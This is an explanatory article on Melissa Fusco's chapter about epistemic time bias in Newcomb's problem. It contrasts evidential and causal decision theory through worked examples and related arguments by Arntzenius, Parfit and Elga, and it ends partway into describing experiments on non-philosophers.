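# Melissa Fusco's "Epistemic Time Bias in Newcomb's Problem"

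## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value an act

*Epistemic Time Bias in Newcomb's Problem* (2018) is a chapter by the philosopher Melissa Fusco, then an assistant professor at Columbia University. It appears on pages 73 to 95 of *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection that Arif Ahmed edited for Cambridge University Press. The chapter is about people who gladly make a choice but would be distressed to learn that they had made it. According to J. Dmitri Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Fusco treats this mismatch as a form of time bias, a preference that changes with an event's place in time, and defends it.

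The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to wide attention in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record on this kind of choice predicted what you would do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. You know all of this, and you want as much money as you can get.

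| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. If money is your only goal, it seems perverse to join the group that almost always ends up with less.

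Two-boxers point out that the predictor packed the boxes yesterday, so nothing you do now can change whether the million is in the opaque box. In either column of the table, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state the world might be in. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the point with a friend who watched the predictor pack the boxes and wants you to do well. Whether the opaque box is empty or full, your friend will advise you to take both. You know this without hearing the advice, so you can follow it even if you have no such friend.

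The same textbook responds to the fact that one-boxers end up richer by pointing out that business-class passengers are richer than people in economy, yet buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. Jack Spencer describes a more careful version of this reply in a review of the volume *Newcomb's Problem*. Anyone who faces a full box is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and anyone who faces an empty one is choosing between nothing and $1,000, so among people with the same options, two-boxers always end up $1,000 ahead. Ahmed, who favours one-boxing, objects in a chapter of his own that two-boxers are using the wrong notion of opportunity. He proposes that you have an opportunity when your confidence in getting something varies with what you intend to do. Everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor then has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are again richer on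 average. Spencer replies that, on this notion, we could improve poor people's opportunities by deluding them into thinking that hard work will make them rich. This is a serious difficulty for Ahmed's proposal, though it probably won't change the minds of many committed one-boxers.

Nozick reported that friends and students split almost evenly, each half "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Philosophers still disagree. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world a hundred questions, including this one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,071 who neither skipped the question nor said they were unfamiliar with it, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards two, and 31% gave some other answer. Decision theorists favoured two boxes much more strongly, by 73% to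 21% in the online breakdown *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, although only 48 of them answered.

### Two formulas

Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states of the world don't depend on what you do, however compelling it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they pass or fail, so they shouldn't study. The mistake is to treat passing as a fixed fact when studying makes it more likely.

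There are two kinds of dependence, however. The contents of the opaque box depend *evidentially* on your choice, since learning that you had one-boxed would be strong evidence that the million was there, but they don't depend on it *causally*. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes account of evidential dependence, while causal decision theory (CDT) takes account only of causal dependence. Evidentialists, who accept EDT, choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had done. Causalists, who accept CDT, choose the act they expect to bring about the best results.

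Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, a later paper defending CDT against a different objection, writes the two theories as formulas that differ in a single term:

EDT: choose the act A with the highest Σ P(S | A) × V(AS)

CDT: choose the act A with the highest Σ P_A(S) × V(AS)

Here A is one of the acts open to you. S is a state, a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out. In Newcomb's problem the states are "the million is in the box" and "the box is empty". V(AS) is the value of doing A in state S, here the dollar amount in the table. Σ means that you do the multiplication for every state and add up the results. Each formula therefore gives a weighted average of the possible outcomes. Evidentialists and causalists disagree about the weights, though they can agree completely about how good the outcomes are.

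P(S | A), the probability of S conditional on A, is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability of A, provided the probability of A isn't zero. On the standard account of how to respond to evidence, if you learn A and nothing else, your new probability for S should be your old P(S | A). Revising your probabilities in this way is called *conditioning*. The evidentialist therefore assesses an act by what you should expect if you learned that you had done it.

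P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that you make A true. Philosophers call this way of revising probabilities *imaging*. Fusco illustrates how it differs from conditional probability with a watch. Suppose you have no idea how wealthy you are, then learn that your watch is a Rolex rather than a Timex. This is good evidence that you are rich, because typically only rich people buy Rolexes. But *bringing it about* that you have a Rolex rather than a Timex makes you poorer, because Rolexes cost much more. So P(rich | Rolex) is higher than your starting probability P(rich), while P_Rolex(rich) is lower.

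Loosely, as Fusco puts it, imaging separates the evidence an act provides from its effects, and moves probability only in line with the effects. So if you are certain that a state S is causally independent of every act open to you, then P_A(S) = P(S) for each such act A. In Newcomb's problem, this means that neither supposing that you one-box nor supposing that you two-box changes your probability that the million is in the opaque box.

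Causalists have other ways of writing their theory. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would be the case". David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do. These versions agree on Newcomb's problem but can diverge in special cases. Fusco regards it as an open question whether the many formal treatments of imaging are all equivalent.

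### A predictor who is right nine times in ten

Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. If you learned that you had one-boxed, you would be 90% confident that the million was in the box. If you learned that you had two-boxed, you would be 10% confident. EDT's formula then gives:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

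Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

These are the *news values* of the two acts. An act's news value is how good you can expect the world to be, given that you do it. The news value of one-boxing is $799,000 higher than that of two-boxing.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher news value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. In Gallow's version of the story the predictor is right only 60% of the time, which would give one-boxing a news value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000 with the payoffs above. Since a weak correlation is enough, choices with this structure may also arise outside science fiction. Gallow gives the example of Calvinists facing temptation. Resisting it is evidence that they are predestined for heaven, although that was decided long ago and they can't change it now.

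For the causalist's calculation, let p be your probability that the million is in the opaque box. Your choice has no influence on the contents, so p has to be the same in both lines:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of p. If you think the box is as likely to be full as empty, the totals are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If you are nearly sure that you will take both boxes, you should be about 90% sure that the predictor predicted it, so p is roughly 0.1 and the totals are about $100,000 and $101,000.

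In that last case, a causalist who fully expects to two-box values two-boxing at about $101,000, just as an evidentialist does, but they disagree about one-boxing. The evidentialist values it at $900,000, because people who one-box usually find a million dollars. The causalist values it at about $100,000, because the box is probably empty and taking it alone won't fill it.

### News value, efficacy and time

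In a 1999 book, the causalist James Joyce called an act's news value its "auspiciousness" and the good it can be expected to bring about its "efficacy". Gibbard and Harper had already drawn this distinction in 1978, with a separate symbol for each quantity. It usually makes no practical difference. Studying for an exam, for example, is a good sign that you will pass and also helps you pass. In Newcomb's problem, however, one-boxing is the auspicious act and two-boxing is the efficacious one.

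Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidentialist theory in 1965, held that someone choosing between two acts has no reason to distinguish preferring an act as news from preferring it as an act, since "he makes the news". Joyce replies, in a passage that *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes at length, that both evaluations are legitimate but only efficacy should settle what you do. A causalist can wish to be the sort of person who turns down the extra $1,000 and still take it. Joyce thinks this also explains why so many people feel torn over the boxes, with "auspiciousness pulling one way and efficacy pulling the other". With the 90% predictor, one-boxing is better as news by $799,000 and two-boxing is better in efficacy by $1,000, so it is no surprise that even convinced two-boxers feel some discomfort.

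People weigh up an act before they do it and usually learn afterwards that they have done it. *Time bias* is a pattern of preference that depends on whether something lies in the past, present or future. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, uses the term without assuming that such preferences are irrational. *Future bias*, the variety that philosophers find hardest to dismiss, is the preference, other things equal, for pains to be past and pleasures still to come. Podgorski's example is walking out of a long-awaited film, sorry that it is over and jealous of friends who haven't seen it yet. A two-boxer's change of attitude doesn't obviously fit that description, because it is the choice that passes from the future into the past, and the money arrives after the choice in any case.

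## Choosing two boxes and being sorry to learn it

According to Gallow's review, Fusco holds that this change of attitude is still a time bias, and defends it. Spencer, in a single sentence on the chapter, writes that both evidentialism and causalism give rise to time bias. If so, switching from CDT to EDT isn't enough to escape it. This account is based on reviews of the volume rather than the chapter itself, and the cases below are illustrations that shouldn't be attributed to Fusco.

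### Before and after the choice

The predictor is right nine times in ten. Before choosing, the causalist evaluates each act by imaging, which means supposing that they perform the act while the contents of the opaque box stay the same. Two-boxing therefore comes out $1,000 ahead of one-boxing.

Once the agent has chosen, their act is a fact they can learn but no longer bring about. The standard response to learning a fact is to condition on it, so news of one-boxing is better than news of two-boxing by $799,000. An agent who wants only money and hasn't changed their mind about the predictor now ranks the two acts in the opposite order from before the choice. The gap in news value is 799 times the gap in efficacy, which is why learning that they two-boxed could be distressing and not just mildly disappointing.

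This reversal requires you to be confident that the predictor is right about people who one-box as well as people who two-box. High overall accuracy is not enough. Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection that, when he first heard the problem, he thought two-boxing so obvious that nearly everyone would do it, so a predictor could say "two boxes" every time and be right about 90% of the time. That predictor would never put a million in anyone's box. One-boxers would leave with nothing, and news that you had one-boxed would be worse by $1,000 than news that you had two-boxed. Fusco's later paper builds the requirement into its description of the predictor by making you equally confident that the predictor foresaw your act, whichever act you suppose you performed.

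### The bad news can come early

You start getting the bad news before you have chosen. As you become more confident that you will take both boxes, you gain evidence that the opaque box is empty. The usual rule for such cases is Jeffrey conditioning, which covers experiences that change your confidence in something without making you certain of it. You average your probabilities for the million given each act, weighting each by your new confidence that you will do that act. If q is your new confidence that you will one-box, your probability for the million is 0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q).

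| Confidence that you will one-box | Probability of the million | Efficacy of one-boxing | Efficacy of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 25% | 30% | $300,000 | $301,000 |
| 0% | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

As an undecided causalist settles on two boxes, the expected value of their choice falls by $400,000. They never get a reason to switch to one box, because two-boxing is $1,000 ahead in every row. Fusco describes this as becoming steadily more pessimistic about the million while the comparison between the acts stays the same, and credits Joyce with observing that Newcomb's problem is unusual in this respect. In many other problems with predictors, CDT's advice can change as you become more confident about what you will do.

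So a causalist who remembers choosing has probably already learned the bad news. The preference is easier to see in someone who hasn't yet learned the news.

### A forgotten choice

Suppose you chose between one box and two last night, but this morning you can't remember which you did. Nobody has opened the opaque box, and a friend who was there is about to tell you what you chose. Which choice do you hope to hear? *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* asks participants a similar question, having them imagine waking up after "a hard night on the town". It suggests that even a two-boxer may well prefer to learn that they one-boxed, since this would tell them they are almost certainly rich.

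How pleased or disappointed you will be depends on what you expected. If you think it equally likely that you took one box or two, your expected winnings are $500,500, and your friend's answer will raise or lower them by $399,500. But if you are a convinced causalist, you may be 95% sure that you took both, which makes your expected winnings $140,950. Hearing that you two-boxed then lowers them by only $39,950, while hearing that you one-boxed raises them by $759,050. In both cases, your expected winnings are $799,000 higher after hearing that you one-boxed than after hearing that you two-boxed.

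You can be sorry to learn that you two-boxed, because of what your choice reveals about the opaque box, without wishing you had done otherwise. You still think that you would have been $1,000 poorer if you had taken one box. By contrast, you would regret the choice itself in *Death in Damascus*, a case by Gibbard and Harper that Fusco discusses. You can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city is listed in an appointment book. The book's entries were made weeks ago, and you are almost certain that it lists the city you will choose. Whichever city you reach, you will believe that you would have survived by going to the other.

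The preference also disappears if you already know what was in the box. Suppose the friend first tells you that the opaque box contained the million. You should now hope to hear that you took both boxes, because then you have $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. The same holds if the box was empty, because then you have $1,000 rather than nothing. You hoped to have one-boxed only because your choice was evidence of what the box contained.

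The forgotten choice resembles a well-known case by Derek Parfit. A patient wakes up in hospital, unable to remember whether they had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or are due to have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope they had the ten hours yesterday, although that means more pain overall. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* uses the term "absolute future bias" for giving past events no value at all in forming such preferences. But Parfit's patient is comparing a past pain with a future one, while someone who has forgotten their choice is comparing two possibilities that are both in the past.

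### Does the preference follow time?

This difference matters for whether "time bias" is the right name. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* defines time bias as a preference about *when* an event happens that is also sensitive to where in time you take the event to be. Parfit's patient fits this definition, but the two-boxer doesn't obviously fit it, since they have no wish for their choice to happen earlier or later. The two-boxer does fit the looser definition, which requires only that a pattern of preference depend on whether something is past, present or future. Even so, we can ask whether the preference changes because of time itself or because of something else that changes at the same moment. Three variations help to separate these possibilities.

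Suppose the predictor filled the boxes on Tuesday, it is now Wednesday, and you will choose on Thursday. If someone who could foresee your choice offered to reveal it, you should hope to hear that you will one-box, because that news would be as good a sign about the box's contents as news of a past choice. So on Wednesday you hope for one-boxing, on Thursday you choose two-boxing, and on Friday you hope to learn that you one-boxed. People with ordinary future bias have different attitudes to the future and the past. Here your attitudes to the future act and the past act agree, and only your attitude on the day you choose is different.

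If you can decide on Wednesday what to do on Thursday, your choice seems to be open already, and to the extent that you can settle it on Wednesday, a causalist should settle on two-boxing. But in that case the date matters only because it affects whether the act is up to you now.

Suppose a friend in the next room is now facing boxes of their own with the same predictor, and you want them to be rich. You should hope that they are taking one box, again because of the $799,000. But if they ask for your advice, you should tell them to take both, because your advice can't fill the box and can only gain them the extra $1,000. Your hope and your advice concern the same act at the same moment, so a difference in time can't explain why they differ.

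Finally, suppose that on Monday, before the prediction, someone offers you a contract that will force you to take one box on Thursday. The predictor takes such contracts into account and is right 90% of the time about people who sign them too, so signing makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in the box. If you would otherwise two-box, the contract raises your expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000, and a causalist should be willing to pay up to $799,000 for it. On Wednesday, after the prediction, the same contract can only cost you $1,000. A causalist should then refuse it even if it is free, and if they have already signed, they should pay up to $1,000 to get out of it. Thursday's choice is still in the future on both days, but by Wednesday the prediction has been made and you can no longer influence what is in the box.

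| Day | Better to learn | Better to bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the prediction | One-boxing, by $799,000 | One-boxing, by $799,000 |
| Wednesday, after the prediction | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| Thursday, while you choose | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| Friday, after the choice | One-boxing, by $799,000 | Nothing left to decide |

The news value of one-boxing never changes. Its efficacy relative to two-boxing does reverse, but when the prediction is made rather than when you choose. On Thursday you have to choose, so efficacy determines which act you prefer that day, and on Friday only news value is left to determine it.

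I therefore think time affects the two-boxer's preferences indirectly. Her preferences depend on whether she can decide an act now, and she can decide each of her acts only for a limited time.

### Hoping for an act and choosing it

On Wednesday, a causalist hopes that they will one-box but refuses a free contract that would make sure of it. They hope to one-box because people who do so usually have a full box, and they refuse the contract because signing it won't fill theirs. This sounds incoherent because we usually try to bring about what we hope for, but the watch example from Fusco's later paper makes it less strange. You might be glad to discover a Rolex on your wrist, but it wouldn't follow that you should go out and buy one.

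The correlation between a later choice and the contents of the opaque box can affect what causalists do today, not just what they hope. Suppose that on Wednesday you can buy an insurance policy that pays $100 if the opaque box is empty. If you are sure you will two-box on Thursday, you should be 90% confident that the box is empty, so the policy is worth $90 to you. If you are sure you will one-box, it is worth only $10. To decide what to pay, a causalist has to predict their own choice and use that prediction as evidence about the box.

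On Thursday the causalist has to decide whether to take one box or both. The correlation between the choice and the contents is as strong as it was on Wednesday, and they can still treat their expected choice as evidence about whether the policy will pay out. But under CDT they can't count that evidence in favour of one-boxing, because one-boxing is now one of the acts they are comparing.

### What "epistemic" adds

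"Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge or evidence", and in Fusco's title it naturally reads as a contrast with biases about the value of things. Parfit's patient has a bias about value, caring less about an hour of pain once it is over, but the two-boxer cares as much about a million dollars after choosing as before. In the formulas for EDT and CDT, the value of each outcome, V(AS), stays the same, and only the probability that multiplies it changes. While the act is open, the causalist uses P_A(S), which leaves out what the act would reveal about the box. Afterwards they use P(S | A), which includes it.

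The causalist therefore treats the evidence that an act provides differently before and after the choice. They still take account of evidence before choosing, and by the time they reach for the boxes they may be almost as pessimistic about the million as they will be the next morning, but they apply the same pessimism to both options.

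## Whether the change of attitude is irrational

A causalist about to take both boxes can predict how they will feel once they have done it. Their opponents can turn this into an argument:

1. A rational person doesn't choose an act if they foresee being sorry to have chosen it.
2. The causalist foresees being sorry to have chosen both boxes.
3. So choosing both boxes is irrational.

"Sorry" could mean that your choice is bad news about your situation, or that you think another choice would have turned out better. The causalist is sorry only in the first sense, and still thinks that one-boxing would have left them poorer. So the argument works only if its first premise forbids acts that will be bad news.

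That premise is too strong. Suppose you find a lump and see a cancer specialist. A year later, after an accident that erased your memory of those months, you find the appointment card. You would be sorry to learn that you went, because people who see cancer specialists often have cancer. But going was the right choice, and would have been even if you had foreseen the accident.

An opponent could point out that you knew about the lump when you made the appointment, so going to it told you nothing new, whereas two-boxing is bad news even given everything you know beforehand. They might then restrict the premise to acts that are worse news than some alternative, given all you know when you choose. But the restricted premise is EDT's rule for choosing, which causalists already reject.

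The premise is more plausible if we read it as forbidding acts that you will later think were worse than an alternative. The traveller in *Death in Damascus* will think this of their choice wherever they go, but the two-boxer never will, so the second premise is false on this reading.

### Arntzenius's principle

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, makes the ban on foreseen regret precise. He names it after the singer Edith Piaf, who regretted nothing, and his formal version is called Desire Reflection:

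Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁(X) is how desirable you find X now, and E₁(Des₂(X)) is how desirable you now expect, on average, to find it later. The principle allows your tastes to change, but it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch. A merchant could charge you ten cents today to change your order and ten cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius admits that you might foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds the pattern worrying.

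His case against EDT needs only the weaker principle that conditioning on new evidence shouldn't by itself produce such a mismatch. He imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and values but then learns something you don't know, and who may tell you only how to act. You should follow the friend's advice, and by the same reasoning you should trust your better-informed future self.

EDT violates this weaker principle. Arntzenius imagines Mary typing her choice into a computer and then seeing what is in the boxes before anyone pays her. By then she isn't certain what she typed. He uses smaller sums, but the result is the same with a million dollars and a thousand. Whether Mary sees the million or an empty box, she would rather have typed "both", because $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000 and $1,000 is better than nothing. She knows this before she looks, but until then she hopes that she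 typed "one".

Suppose that, before looking, she thinks it equally likely that she typed either answer:

| What Mary typed | News value before looking | Average news value she expects after looking |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $501,000 |

Before Mary looks, her probability for the million given that she typed "one" is 90%. After she looks, it will be either 100% or 0%, and she thinks these equally likely, so she expects it to average 50%. Her unconditional probability for the million, however, is 50% before she looks, and she expects it to average 50% afterwards. CDT uses only unconditional probabilities here, so it gives the figures in the right-hand column before and after she looks, and satisfies the principle.

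The blog post *Desire Reflection* questions this verdict on EDT. It derives a similar principle from the standard one for beliefs. The principle is that, on the supposition that you will later rationally value an act at some amount, you should value it at that amount now. Mary satisfies this version because, supposing that she will see the million, she already values one-boxing at $1,000,000. An evidentialist can add that Arntzenius takes the wrong average, since Mary should evaluate one-boxing using the probability that she will see the million *if she one-boxes*. This gives 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and removes the mismatch.

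This is a reasonable reply to the formula, but it doesn't answer the objection about the friend. A friend who can see into the opaque box will advise taking both boxes, whatever it contains. An evidentialist who hasn't looked must ignore this advice, even though she knows what it will be and would agree with it if she looked.

An evidentialist may even pay not to look. Suppose she can open the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time both about people who look and about people who don't. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so her expected payoff if she looks is $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, so her expected payoff is $900,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 not to look, although looking can't change what is in the box. A causalist takes both boxes either way and has no reason to pay.

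In one of Arntzenius's own examples, information costs the evidentialist money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no further information, an evidentialist bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average. But suppose that a perfect predictor tells her before each game whether she will win her bet. She would rather win $2 than $1, and would rather lose $1 than $2, so she always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. A causalist keeps betting on the Yankees, but only if she has no opinion yet about which bet she will place. If she were sure she would back the Yankees, she would infer from "you will lose" that the Red Sox were going to win.

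Mary's reversal may help illustrate the time bias that, according to Spencer, Fusco finds in evidentialism. However, the example is Arntzenius's, and the change comes from what Mary sees, not the date.

But causalists can't simply adopt the ban on regret. Arntzenius discusses a case by Andy Egan in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because then he dies too, while not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks he has only a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so the efficacy of pressing is 8.9. If he becomes sure he will press, that probability rises to 90% and the efficacy falls to −89 (Arntzenius prints −80, apparently a slip). If he decides not to press, he becomes sure he isn't a psychopath and wishes he were pressing.

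Arntzenius concludes that CDT needs revising. On his proposal, Johnny should finish deliberating with about 10% confidence that he will press, the point at which neither option looks better than the other. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, since the theory now evaluates Johnny's beliefs about what he will do and no longer guides his choice.

CDT passes Arntzenius's test in Newcomb's problem because he measures desirability by efficacy both before and after the evidence comes in. If causalists' preferences on Friday reflect news value instead, they violate the full principle, since on Thursday they prefer two-boxing and know that on Friday they will hope to have one-boxed. They still don't violate the weaker principle, because the reversal comes from evaluating the act differently and not merely from conditioning on evidence. To fault them, an opponent would have to show that it is irrational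 to choose by efficacy and hope by news value.

### Parfit's patient

Parfit's patient, who would rather have had ten hours of surgery yesterday than face one hour today, also has preferences that predictably reverse. A week earlier, they would probably have chosen the single hour. If the patient is rational, a foreseeable reversal doesn't by itself show that the causalist is irrational.

*Bias Towards the Future* surveys the arguments about whether such preferences are rational. Critics call them arbitrary. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held that an experience doesn't matter more just because it is closer to the present, and critics of future bias say it doesn't matter less just because it is past. Many philosophers think we are biased about our own operations but neutral about other people's, and it is hard to see why it should matter whose operation it is.

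Defenders reply that time really passes, so past pain is over while future pain is still to come. This is intuitive but, according to the survey, "notoriously difficult" to turn into a clear argument. Critics say instead that we evolved to care less about the past because we can't affect it. That could explain the patient's hope without justifying it. Podgorski likewise finds it surprisingly hard to justify our ordinary attitudes to time.

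Tom Dougherty argues that future bias can also leave you worse off. You know that you will have either four hours of surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday alone, but you don't know which. You dislike risk, so before Tuesday you take a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the first schedule and lengthens it by 31 on the second. On Wednesday, temporary amnesia keeps you from knowing which schedule you are on. You now care only about the pain still to come, so you take another pill that adds 30 minutes on the first schedule and removes 30 on the second. Together, the pills give you one more minute of pain on either schedule.

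| | Surgery on both days | Surgery on Thursday only |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain at first | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| After the early pill | 4 hours 31 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes |
| After the late pill | 5 hours 1 minute | 3 hours 1 minute |

Each pill makes the outcome you fear most less bad, but taking both guarantees an extra minute of pain. Dougherty concludes that either future bias or this aversion to risk is irrational, and he thinks it is future bias.

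Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan's argument combines future bias with a wish to avoid regret. Billy can eat a cookie now or a slightly smaller one in an hour, and he doesn't care at all about past pleasures. If he eats now, he will soon wish he had waited, but if he waits, he will never regret it, because by the time he has eaten the smaller cookie both pleasures would be in the past. So he waits for the smaller cookie, and either his future bias or his policy of avoiding regret must be at fault. If you think future bias is harmless, you have a reason to doubt the first premise of the argument against two-boxing.

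In *Rationality and Success*, Greene argues that the patient and the causalist are closely alike. Standard decision theory privileges the time of decision, and ordinary future bias gives more weight to what is still to come. He treats both as a bias towards the present that tends to make people less successful. This supports calling the causalist's pattern a time bias, but Greene criticises the bias, while Fusco defends the causalist's form of it. Causalists can question whether success is the right test of rationality. Arntzenius imagines a predictor who enriches people who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. These people end up richer than both causalists and evidentialists, but he doesn't think this makes them more rational.

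The arbitrariness objection applies much more clearly to the patient than to the causalist, who doesn't value anything less because it is past.

It is also harder to exploit the causalist's change of attitude. Dougherty's patient acts on their new preferences by taking the second pill. But nobody can sell the causalist a different past choice, and carrying out a choice they were already sure of doesn't change what they would pay for a bet on the box's contents. The closest case to exploitation is the contract to one-box, which a causalist would pay to sign on Monday and pay to escape on Wednesday. A causalist who foresaw this would insist on a contract they couldn't escape. That reversal comes from the prediction on Tuesday and would occur even if nobody ever regretted two-boxing.

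### Coherence over time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue for one-boxing without appealing to regret. They think a decision is rational only if the reasons for it cohere with the person's other beliefs, desires and dispositions. In their version of the problem, the predictor interviews you before filling the box. Your psychology influences both the prediction and your choice, so they treat everything from the interview to the choice as one process.

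They compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has gone, so it can't affect the shot. But a golfer with a sore shoulder who plans to stop at the moment of impact will keep hitting bad shots, because the parts of a swing aren't independent. Similarly, they say, the only reliable way to get the million is to be disposed to take one box and then follow through.

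Viger and colleagues also reject the two-boxer's claim about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone takes one box and wins a million. Lewis would say that she would have had an extra $1,000 if she had taken both, because what was already in the box would have been the same. Viger and colleagues reply that she would have taken both only if her psychology had been different, and then the predictor would have noticed and left the box empty. Philosophers call this a *backtracking* counterfactual, because it reasons from a different choice back to a different past. But they agree with the two-boxer that a friend who takes her place at the last minute, without having been interviewed, should take both boxes.

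Causalists can accept that your psychology is a common cause of the prediction and the choice. The common cause explains how your choice can be evidence about what is in the box without affecting it, and Viger and colleagues concede that the final choice doesn't put the million there. A causalist can also agree that you benefit from being disposed to one-box before the interview, but it doesn't follow that you should take one box after the predictor has packed it.

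The golf analogy doesn't close this gap. Planning to stop the swing early spoils the golfer's shot because the plan affects how they hit the ball. But if you decide to take both boxes only after the prediction, your decision can't affect what the predictor did. Coherence alone doesn't favour taking just one box either, since a lifelong two-boxer who takes both is acting in character.

Neal (2026) objects in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a different conclusion. Viger and colleagues say that even a last-minute change of heart is preceded by signs that the predictor can detect. That would explain the predictor's accuracy, but the change of heart still wouldn't alter the contents of the box.

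Viger and colleagues also appeal to the case of a perfect predictor, in which nobody could leave with $1,001,000. Neal argues that almost perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, you couldn't tell whether you were the person or the simulation, so your choice might determine the prediction. In that case, he says, CDT itself recommends taking one box.

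### Elga's two bets

A causalist's beliefs about what they will do can change while they deliberate, and Fusco uses this in her 2023 paper to answer a dilemma posed by Adam Elga. Suppose you are very confident in D, a theory on which the laws of nature and the past together determine everything you do. In the first bet, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. It seems you should raise your hand.

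The second bet is a Newcomb problem. H is a description of the distant past that, together with D, implies that you raise your hand. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your hand down. Since you can't affect the distant past, a causalist should keep their hand down.

Elga proves that no single set of probabilities can support both choices. His proof uses four of the probabilities that CDT assigns on the supposition that you perform an act:

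- If you raise your hand, *a* is the probability that D and H are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D false.
- If you keep it down, *d* is the probability that H is true and D false, and *f* the probability that both are false.

Elga gives no probability to cases that D rules out, such as D and H both being true while your hand stays down. Raising your hand in the first bet then requires *a* > *d* + *f*. In the second bet, a causalist should keep their hand down however small the extra payment is, which requires *a* + *b* ≤ *d*. These requirements cannot both hold, because together they give *d* + *f* < *a* ≤ *d* − *b*, which would make *f* + *b* negative, and Elga assumes that both are positive.

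Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that you must use the same probabilities in both bets when you act. You become more confident in H as you become confident that you will raise your hand in the first bet, and less confident in H as you become confident that you will keep it down in the second. You can therefore start both bets with the same probabilities and finish with different ones. Elga's proof shows that you can't make both choices using the same final probabilities, but this is a problem for CDT only if you also can't make both when you start with the same probabilities.

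Elga could instead ask you to face both bets at once and settle them with a single movement of your hand. Fusco replies that you would then have to add the payoffs. Keeping your hand down still earns the extra $1,000, but it probably loses you the prize from the first bet. If that prize is worth more than $1,000, keeping your hand down no longer dominates, and a causalist isn't committed to it.

In the same paper Fusco favours choosing, where possible, an act that still looks no worse than any alternative as you become certain you will do it. Decision theorists call such an act *ratifiable*. This rule forbids choices that you can foresee you will judge to be mistakes, but allows choices that are merely bad news. Two-boxing satisfies the rule because taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better than taking one when you are certain you will take both.

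## Whether two-boxers have these preferences

A causalist who trusts the predictor and wants only money should take both boxes and then hope to learn that they took only one. In two experiments, Preston Greene, Andrew J. Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen tested whether ordinary two-boxers hope for this (*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, *Synthese*, 2024). The researchers expected two-boxers to prefer the news that they had one-boxed, but in both experiments most preferred the news that they had two-boxed.

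### The two experiments

Participants imagined being on a game show and deciding whether to take or refuse $1,000. Before the show, a machine had predicted their decision. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1,000,000 went into their bank account. Otherwise, nothing did. The machine had made two million predictions without an error, and participants couldn't check their account before the show. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to two-boxing, and refusing it to one-boxing. Joyce uses a similar version, in which a psychologist offers you the $1,000 on your way to the bank.

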